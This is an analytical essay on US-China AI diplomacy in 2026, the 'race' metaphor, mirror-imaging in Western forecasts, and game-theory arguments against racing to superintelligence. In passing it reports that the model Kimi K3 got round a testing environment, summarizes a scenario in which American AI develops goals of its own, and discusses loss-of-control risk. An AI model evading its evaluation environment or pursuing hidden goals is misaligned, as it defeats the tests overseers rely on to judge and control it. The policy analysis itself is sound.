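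Early on the 24th, while Xi was in Washington on a state visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) also quotes him as saying that America's guardrail was its Justice Department. Xi's remarks at the White House that day don't match Trump's account of China's position. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. In China's record of the talks, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

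At the end of the visit, both governments announced that they would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)" wherever the Chinese State Council refers to AI.

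The American wording could easily make readers think the two countries had agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, including chatbots. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use his term too and gave regulators 60 days to write a legal definition, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

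The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, "super intelligence", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese announcement gives no sign of such an agreement. Asked about the change, the foreign ministry said that China "respects" it and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The reply politely avoided an argument with Trump over vocabulary. It does not show whether Beijing expects superintelligence, and it is not evidence that China has accepted an American goal.

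The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao was blunter, arguing in a policy journal that a new name does nothing about AI's failure to raise productivity much outside the technology industry. Jiang thinks current models cannot learn the unwritten skills of factory work, and prefers the AI Plus approach, in which small firms adapt open models to their own trades. Given this response to the word "super", Jiang probably does not believe that AGI is close.

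### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The leaders met again on 19 November, for about an hour, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

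After the meeting, Trump spoke of an agreement. The blogger jacquesthibs reported his phrase as "joint guardrails". *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) quotes an NBC interview in which he said it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition".

The Chinese record is much shorter. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, between its coverage of drugs and telephone fraud and its coverage of Taiwan. Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and should keep AI under human control. The report records one agreement, to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, but presents the sentence on AI only as Xi's view.

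Bessent then told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions by itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. The agreement would go well beyond the promise Xi and President Biden made in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But a week later neither side had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

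| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next round after September | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Guardrails | Agreed in Shenzhen, but undefined | Not mentioned |
| Military decisions | People always involved | Not mentioned, but AI in general should stay under human control |
| Status of what Xi said about AI in Shenzhen | An agreement | Something the two countries should do |

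The differences could have innocent explanations. Chinese summaries of such meetings are brief and omit a lot, and Trump likes to announce deals. Trump is also an unreliable source on Xi's views, because in eight weeks he went from saying China opposed guardrails to saying Xi wanted some. In Shenzhen, Trump also said he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the two leaders' approaches as contrasting.

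By 5 December neither government appeared to have reported the November round of the dialogue. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may have decided that the leaders' conversation was enough. The American wording would fit the second explanation more easily than the Chinese wording. The leaders' next chance to say more is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Chinese objections to the word "race"

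*Beijing Review*, a state-run English-language weekly, discussed the word "race" directly after the Washington visit. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), contributor Edemilson Paraná accepts that the two countries are rivals and doesn't expect their competition to ease. But he thinks the metaphor hides how much AI depends on researchers, chips, companies and open-source software that cross borders.

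Paraná also thinks the word "race" serves particular interests. American companies use it to argue for data centres and light regulation, and he quotes OpenAI's statement that the United States "can and must win". His most important argument is that believing in a race can create one. If each side assumes the other will use any pause to get ahead, both will speed up, even if neither government wants a race. American restrictions make China work harder at self-reliance, and Washington sees the results as a reason for more restrictions.

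In November, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chen Yixin's warning about American models attacking Chinese infrastructure could lead officials in Beijing to the same conclusion.

This is a good argument, but it doesn't show that China isn't racing, since leaders could be in a race they never wanted. The essay also carries little authority because an outside contributor signed it and the magazine publishes it for foreigners.

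Xi said in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". State outlets are more combative. AsiaOne reports that they increasingly accuse the United States of building an "AI Iron Curtain". The day before Xi's speech, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, wrote that China was seeking to build "another order", a goal that implies continued rivalry.

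The language used at home is even more competitive, including "commanding heights" and, in the week before the conference, Cai Qi's "major-country competition". These statements don't strictly contradict the diplomatic ones, since Beijing can want to lead in AI and also object when others try to exclude it. But the vocabulary clearly changes with the audience, so we can infer very little about how Xi thinks from the absence of the word "competition" in Shanghai.

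### Testing the two explanations

Beijing may reject the idea of a race because it doesn't want one, or because it is behind. A trailing country gains if other countries take its side and if the leader slows down. Both explanations fit the speeches, so telling them apart requires looking at what Beijing does or would agree to.

| Subject | If Beijing doesn't want a race | If it is behind and wants time or support |
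|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Accept outside checks on the most advanced laboratories in both countries | Offer dialogue and principles, but keep outsiders away from Chinese laboratories |
| Limits on its own companies | Accept limits that would stop Chinese companies as well as American ones | Favour limits that only American companies are close to reaching |
| Open release of models | Keep allowing it even if Chinese models take the lead | Allow it while it wins users, then restrict it as Chinese models catch up |

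There is almost no evidence by which to judge Beijing's position on inspection. The exchange that Bessent described would let each government hear how the other tests models, but not examine any of them. If China refused to go further, the refusal would be hard to interpret, because Beijing is secretive about much less important things than AI laboratories. Acceptance would be far more informative. Meanwhile, because Trump dislikes regulation, Xi can call for safeguards with little risk that Washington will ask him to let inspectors in.

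Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina that China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the large general models on which companies build their products. Schaefer expects that to change soon, with more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. If Beijing didn't wait for Washington to act before stopping a leading Chinese company from training or releasing a model, it would give up progress that a government trying to win a race would want to keep. The reason would matter, though, because Beijing might still be acting out of concern for political stability.

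Open release fits the second explanation better at present. Xi praised open-source AI on the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Schaefer sees a rare opportunity for China to make other countries dependent on its technology while cheap American alternatives are scarce. But officials were already considering limits on foreign access that month, and in October they proposed export controls that cover large language models. This is roughly the sequence one would expect if China shares its models while it is behind and keeps them to itself as it catches up.

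But Arcesati says it is unclear whether officials are worried about unsafe models or about know-how leaking abroad, and training costs are also pushing companies towards closed models. Knowing whom the restrictions cover would help show the motive. Safety would be the likelier reason if Beijing withheld a dangerous model from Chinese companies as well as foreign ones, while competitive advantage would be likelier if only foreigners lost access.

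The second explanation also combines two motives. There is plenty of evidence that Beijing wants support from other countries, which WAICO, the training places and the free models all help it win, but much less that it is trying to slow the Americans down. Xi has not asked for a pause, and the *Global Times* attacked Anthropic's proposal for a slowdown. Xi does ask for an end to "overstretching" national security, but that would mainly help China go faster by loosening controls on chips.

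Lu's account of the timing also counts against the idea that China talks about safety only to hold back the leader. She thinks Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while their own models lagged, and became more forward about it as those models approached the frontier. A government that cared about safety only as a way to slow its rival should have lost interest as the gap closed. Lu leaves open whether the change is sincere, because a country that wants to lead also has to show that it takes other people's fears seriously.

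The new incident channel may be an easier test than inspection. Britain's AI Security Institute has already seen Kimi K3 get round a testing environment. If something similar happens inside a Chinese laboratory, where no foreigner is watching, Beijing will have to decide whether to tell Washington. Doing so would mean admitting a weakness to a rival, and the only gain would be a lower risk for both.

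## The charge that Western forecasts attribute American aims to China

Many American officials believe that China is racing to AGI or soon will be. Critics say this belief describes Silicon Valley much better than Beijing, because Americans have assumed that China's leaders want what some American companies want. If Beijing told Washington about an accident in a Chinese laboratory, the belief would affect how American officials interpreted the news.

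### What the forecasts and officials assume

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read case for racing in June 2024. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence would let its owner defeat even a nuclear power, and that a lead of months might be enough. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks China could compete by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms.

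Yet Aschenbrenner doesn't claim that China's leaders already want any of this. He writes about what will happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI". He admits that he doesn't know the party's intentions but recommends planning for an all-out Chinese effort. He thinks rapid progress, soaring AI revenue and enormous computing clusters will alert Beijing, much as they will Washington.

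AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, dates this awakening to mid-2026. China's leader has long preferred factories to software and has avoided a big push on AI, but hawks in the Party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race, and he begins to nationalise Chinese AI research. China is only a few months behind as superintelligence approaches, so the Americans press on despite signs that their AI has goals of its own. According to the scenario's summary, such a race will end in war, a deal or "effective surrender". Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* dismisses the story as speculative science fiction, but quotes its American characters' motivating fear that they will "catastrophically lose to China" if they stop.

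Other Americans have made claims about what China is already doing. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman warned American spy agencies in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation is about American policy, but the word "racing" implies that the United States has a competitor.

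Companies made similar arguments to the new administration. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times, including in every proposal, from building data centres to loosening copyright.

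On 13 September 2026, the day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, Trump was asked whether the industry should slow down. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He did not mention AGI or say what he thought China's leaders believed.

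Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* finds the same idea in the administration's July 2025 action plan, which it says treats AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". But officials have disagreed about what the finish line is. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, Trump's AI czar at the time, said winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. That kind of contest for customers could go on indefinitely.

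### Mirror-imaging and the missile gap

Intelligence analysts call the mistake that the critics describe "mirror-imaging", which means filling gaps in their knowledge of another country by assuming that its leaders will do what their own leaders would do in the same position. Analysts are most tempted to do this when they have little direct evidence, as is the case with Xi Jinping's view of AGI. The mistake is hard to notice because the same reasoning would be sensible if applied to their own leaders.

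The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a partial example. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile before the United States had one that worked. A year later American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 by about 1961. The analysts knew roughly what Soviet factories could build, and assumed that Soviet leaders would want a large force as soon as possible, as American leaders would have in their position. By September 1961 the analysts had satellite photographs, and cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Nikita Khrushchev had considered his first missile too clumsy to build in large numbers and was waiting for a better one, while building hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could reach Europe.

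Mirror-imaging was only one cause of the inflated estimates of Soviet missiles. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, produced the highest estimates, and Khrushchev boasted about an arsenal he didn't have. American AI companies have a similar interest in China being seen as a strong rival, but China's leaders hardly mention AGI, let alone boast about it as Khrushchev did about missiles. Americans who believe in a Chinese AGI programme therefore have less excuse than the missile analysts had.

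### The charge as an argument

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, has done most to develop the charge. He wrote the September 2025 essay in The Wire China with Kristy Loke, and has called the race for lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction". His argument has roughly these steps:

1. There is a race to AGI between two countries only if both believe that the first to reach it will gain a lasting advantage.
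2. Leading American companies, and some people in Washington, believe this.
3. The documents and spending of China's leaders don't show that they do.
4. The people who describe China as racing gain from that description.
5. The race is therefore among American companies, and the Chinese competitor in their story is mostly a reflection of themselves.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it can dominate the rest, a country's security depends on who controls it, and somebody else is racing or is likely to. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes only the last. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he even considers it plausible that AI will at some point allow the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely.

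The second premise is true of some Americans. Amadori and colleagues call the belief the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead keeps growing until the leader can invent weapons that easily disarm everyone else. Transformer describes how such ideas became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release and shaped the Biden administration's chip controls. American Affairs traces some of them to the effective altruist and rationalist communities, whose early writers on AI safety influenced OpenAI's mission. If the idea has such a particular history, an analyst shouldn't assume that the Politburo arrived at it independently.

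But American policy has never consistently followed the doctrine. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) observes that most people in US politics wanted a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence. The US government later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes this as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently raced either. So it would be more accurate to say the forecasts attribute to China the aims of several American companies and their allies in government.

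The third premise depends on the evidence about adoption, speeches and money, which mostly supports it. Transformer also cites a *People's Daily* article in which China's main planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. It quotes Graham Webster of Stanford, who says Americans tell a heroic story in which one laboratory reaches AGI and humanity enters a new era. He doesn't see such a story in most Chinese discussion. Liang Wenfeng's "main quest" is fairly close to that story, but he speaks for DeepSeek rather than for China's leaders.

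Some of the support for this premise is now out of date. The Wire China essay reported that in 2025 most influential policy advisers in China were unconvinced that AGI was imminent. It also considered Beijing's support for open-source AI unlikely to weaken soon. Thirteen months later Beijing proposed export controls that cover large language models, although it has let leading developers keep releasing theirs. Forecasts based on the critics' picture of a relaxed and practical Beijing can therefore be poor too.

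The Jamestown Foundation rejects the third premise and calls AGI a top-priority project for the Party. This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because the foundation's evidence doesn't show that China's leaders expect whoever builds AGI first to dominate. The historian Ferguson (2026) instead disputes the conclusion, describing two AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Ferguson and the critics can both be right if he means a general contest for power and they mean a race to build AGI.

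### Who gains from the story

Transformer gives many examples of people who have profited from talk of a Chinese threat. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition could leave America behind Chinese competitors. Scale AI and Palantir, a company that sells software to armed forces, both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China. Scale won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir contracts worth up to $10 billion. In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing said it would let China take the lead. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, which would all benefit from the build-out he recommends.

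People with an interest in claiming that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence may still be right, and some were presumably sincere. Their interests help explain why the claim spread and why nobody in the industry made checking it a priority.

Companies draw opposite conclusions from the same threat. Anthropic has argued for tighter controls on chip exports to keep China from building powerful AI first. Nvidia opposes them and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. If companies can cite the threat to support whatever policy they already favour, they probably didn't arrive at those policies by studying China's leaders.

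The critics are also a fairly small group. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and both *Against racing to AGI* and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh for their claims about China. The four sources therefore offer more arguments than one would, but they are not independent assessments of Chinese intentions.

### The replies

Defenders of the forecasts can say that the critics have misread them. Aschenbrenner never said that Xi believed in AGI in 2024. In AI 2027, China's leader starts out suspicious of software and more interested in manufacturing, much as the critics describe Xi, and changes his mind because of what the Americans are doing. Evidence that Beijing prefers AI adoption today is consistent with both the forecasts and the critics' view.

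This reply is correct, but the forecasts can also be tested against what has happened since. Several developments that Aschenbrenner expected to wake Beijing have at least partly happened. American companies announced hundreds of billions of dollars of AI spending for 2026, and AI writes much of the code at companies in both countries. Mid-2026 has also passed without any public sign that China is nationalising AI research. Beijing has restricted its researchers' travel, bought a share of DeepSeek and agreed to "explore" general AI. That is more than it had done in 2024 but far less than the forecasts describe. A forecaster can reasonably answer that the timing was always a guess, but that answer gets weaker each year that China doesn't react as predicted.

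Chinese leaders can also change course quickly. Xi's government kept its strict Covid controls long after most countries had dropped theirs, then abandoned most of them within weeks at the end of 2022. Aschenbrenner gives the example of Google, which looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out but was competing seriously a year and a half later. ChinaTalk sided on balance with its sceptic in early 2025, but warned that its conclusion might not last. It said that a radical concentration of resources, together with a new tone in public statements, would change its view.

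The comparisons with Covid and Google have a limit. Ending lockdowns required only an order, and Google already had the researchers and the chips. If Xi decided tomorrow to win a race to AGI, he would still have to obtain the chips, so the balance of power would not change until well after he changed his mind. That delay would give other governments some time to notice, but it would also give Xi a reason to decide early, before the outcome was clear.

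Another reply is that Beijing may be hiding its intentions. In ChinaTalk's debate, the sceptic quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, as saying that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The believer calls this diplomatic rhetoric meant to avoid alarming the Americans. It may well be, but secrecy would only explain why evidence of a race is missing. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that a government could hide a superintelligence project for long, since rivals could watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements. They were writing about an American project, but a Chinese one would also need electricity for its data centres.

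One reply is that people who see Beijing as cautious and practical may be projecting too, because that is how they would run China. In September 1962 American intelligence judged it unlikely that Khrushchev would put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because the risk seemed unreasonable. Less than a month later a spy plane photographed the missiles there. American analysts had therefore erred in both directions within a few years, having earlier expected a build-up that Khrushchev hadn't chosen.

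The critics may also be reading their own preferences into Xi's aims. An economist who thinks of AI as a technology like electricity will find it natural that Xi should care about factories, and someone who hopes for a treaty has a reason to see a willing partner. Neither preference is evidence about Xi, and this is a good reason to be less confident in the pragmatic reading. But that reading is still better supported, because officials are carrying out a large adoption programme and the forecasters have no comparable evidence for theirs.

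### What the charge damages

A claim about what Chinese leaders believe now can be wrong even if a forecast of what they will do turns out right. The table separates the two for the main American statements.

| Statement | About the present | About the future | Damage from the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman to intelligence officials, 2017 | China has an AGI "Manhattan Project" | Nothing specific | Severe, since nothing public supports it |
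| US-China Commission, 2024 | Implied by the word "racing" | Nothing specific | Serious, if the case for the programme needs an existing rival |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Intentions unknown | An all-out effort once AGI looks near | Weakens one of his reasons, but the forecast could still come true |
| AI 2027 | A reluctant leader until mid-2026 | Nationalised research and a close race | Slight, and its dates are a bigger problem |
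| Trump, 2026 | China is competing in AI | Nothing specific | Slight, because he doesn't mention AGI |

Aschenbrenner expects the Party to recognize AGI's importance much as the American government will, which is mirror-imaging applied to the future. Officials who have long thought of AI as a tool for industry might respond to the same breakthroughs by ordering more robots. But he could give a better reason for his forecast. Whatever a government thought of AGI beforehand, it might take precautions if a rival announced that it was about to gain complete military dominance. The charge hardly affects this argument, which depends on ordinary fear and not on Beijing sharing Silicon Valley's ideas.

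That better reason creates a problem for Aschenbrenner's advice. Katzke and Futerman point out that the argument for racing depends on the rival knowing what superintelligence could do. If China's leaders don't yet know, the United States has no rival to beat, and a huge American project would be likely to alert them. Aschenbrenner could answer that data centres and good security take years to build, so America can't wait until it is certain that China is racing. He treats a Chinese effort as a planning assumption, and planning for the worst is often sensible, but less so when the plan makes a Chinese effort more likely.

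### How belief in a race can create one

The American chip controls of October 2022 fit the cycle of restriction and self-reliance that Paraná described in *Beijing Review*. According to Transformer, one motive for them was concern that China might reach AGI first. The controls gave even Chinese officials who knew nothing about AGI a reason to spend more on Chinese chips, and Americans who already suspected an AGI programme could then cite that spending as evidence. Each government could honestly describe its own conduct as defensive and still doubt that the other's was, so the cycle can continue.

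Race talk also makes it harder to argue for restraint inside each country. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its action plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Advocates of restraint in Beijing need to show that the United States might also hold back, and American statements about winning make that harder. Chinese talk of "commanding heights" creates the same problem for advocates of restraint in Washington.

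Something similar happened after the missile gap. By late 1961 American leaders knew that the gap was in their favour, but they went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built up its own force after its retreat from Cuba, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Moscow had several reasons for the buildup and might have built the missiles anyway. Still, American analysts had wrongly predicted a large Soviet force in 1958, and a decade later that force existed.

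### A race that neither side wants

Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma. The game theory table below uses their numbers, with the countries' names added. A higher number means a better outcome for that country, and only the comparisons matter.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **The United States races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

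Suppose Washington is sure that China will hold back. Its payoff is 10 if it holds back too and only 2 if it races, because a lone racer might still lose control of its AI or provoke a war. If Washington is sure that China will race, its payoff is 0 if it holds back and 1 if it races, so it races. China faces the same payoffs. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, but so is a race that leaves both countries much worse off. The outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

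In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is better whatever the other side does. The table would show a prisoner's dilemma if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2. Much of the argument about racing is about that number, which will be high for someone who thinks a lone winner could safely dominate the world and low for someone who expects the winner to lose control of its own AI.

Governments are never sure what a rival will do, so Washington's choice depends on how likely it thinks China is to hold back. Let *p* be that probability. With the numbers above, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which is true when *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent.

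That threshold is very low because Katzke and Futerman rate being left behind as only slightly worse than a mutual race. An American who fears permanent Chinese domination would rate being left behind far lower. The next table keeps 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race, but changes the other two values.

| Value of racing alone | Value of being left behind | Restraint is better if the chance that the rival holds back is above |
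|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 8 | 0 | 33% |
| 8 | −10 | 85% |

In every row, both countries prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. But in the last row, a government that is 80 per cent confident its rival will hold back will race anyway. This is why a mistake about Beijing's intentions could be so harmful. If the true chance that China would hold back is 90 per cent, and Americans who have heard about a Chinese AGI race for years put it at 50 per cent, they will start a race that they would have avoided with better information. A government could also make the opposite mistake and trust a China that was secretly racing, which would give it the worst outcome in the table.

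Katzke and Futerman give another example in which Washington's decision depends on its estimate of China. Suppose Washington thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control. Washington will then build it and accept the 10 per cent risk to human survival. If it lowered its estimate for China from 20 per cent to 5, it would decide not to build it by the same reasoning.

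### What the papers against racing conclude

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' main assumption, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and argue that it makes a race self-defeating. A rival that saw such an advantage coming might attack data centres to prevent it. A system able to defeat every army would be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. Whoever controlled it could also overpower everyone at home, which would undermine the democracy the race was supposed to protect. They conclude that the United States and China should agree not to build superintelligence, and that each should check that the other is complying.

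Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt the decisive advantage itself. Very advanced AI might easily defeat a country with today's AI but not one that is only a step or two behind. Laggards can also steal models, copy them through distillation or sabotage the leader. The two philosophers express their argument by revising a payoff table twice:

| Version | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Left behind |
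|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the last version. This is strictly true, since a country whose rival holds back gets 3 either way. But racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races, so a cautious government with these payoffs would race. To get the result they want, they need racing alone to be worth less than mutual restraint, as it is in Katzke and Futerman's table. They give a reason for this in a footnote, that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, but they leave it out of the numbers.

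Their case against racing therefore depends more on influencing the rival than on the table. They take no position on what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race, because they think no opponent is certain to. A country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and it can offer cooperation or threaten to disrupt a dangerous project. They are wary of such threats because an attack on a data centre could lead to nuclear war.

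They also argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, talent still moved between laboratories and countries, and many leading models were open. Beijing's travel restrictions and proposed export controls have since weakened the points about talent and open models in China, though both measures also make sense for a government that only wants to protect a valuable industry.

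Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026, after most of those changes. They write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and conduct, but may feel compelled to if the American story takes hold. In a race, both countries would risk being overtaken, going to war and losing control of AI. They want Washington to work on AI safety alone and with China, and think joint safety research might succeed even if a treaty limiting AI proves impossible to verify. Safety research would also be useful if they are wrong about Beijing, because whoever reached superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to control it.
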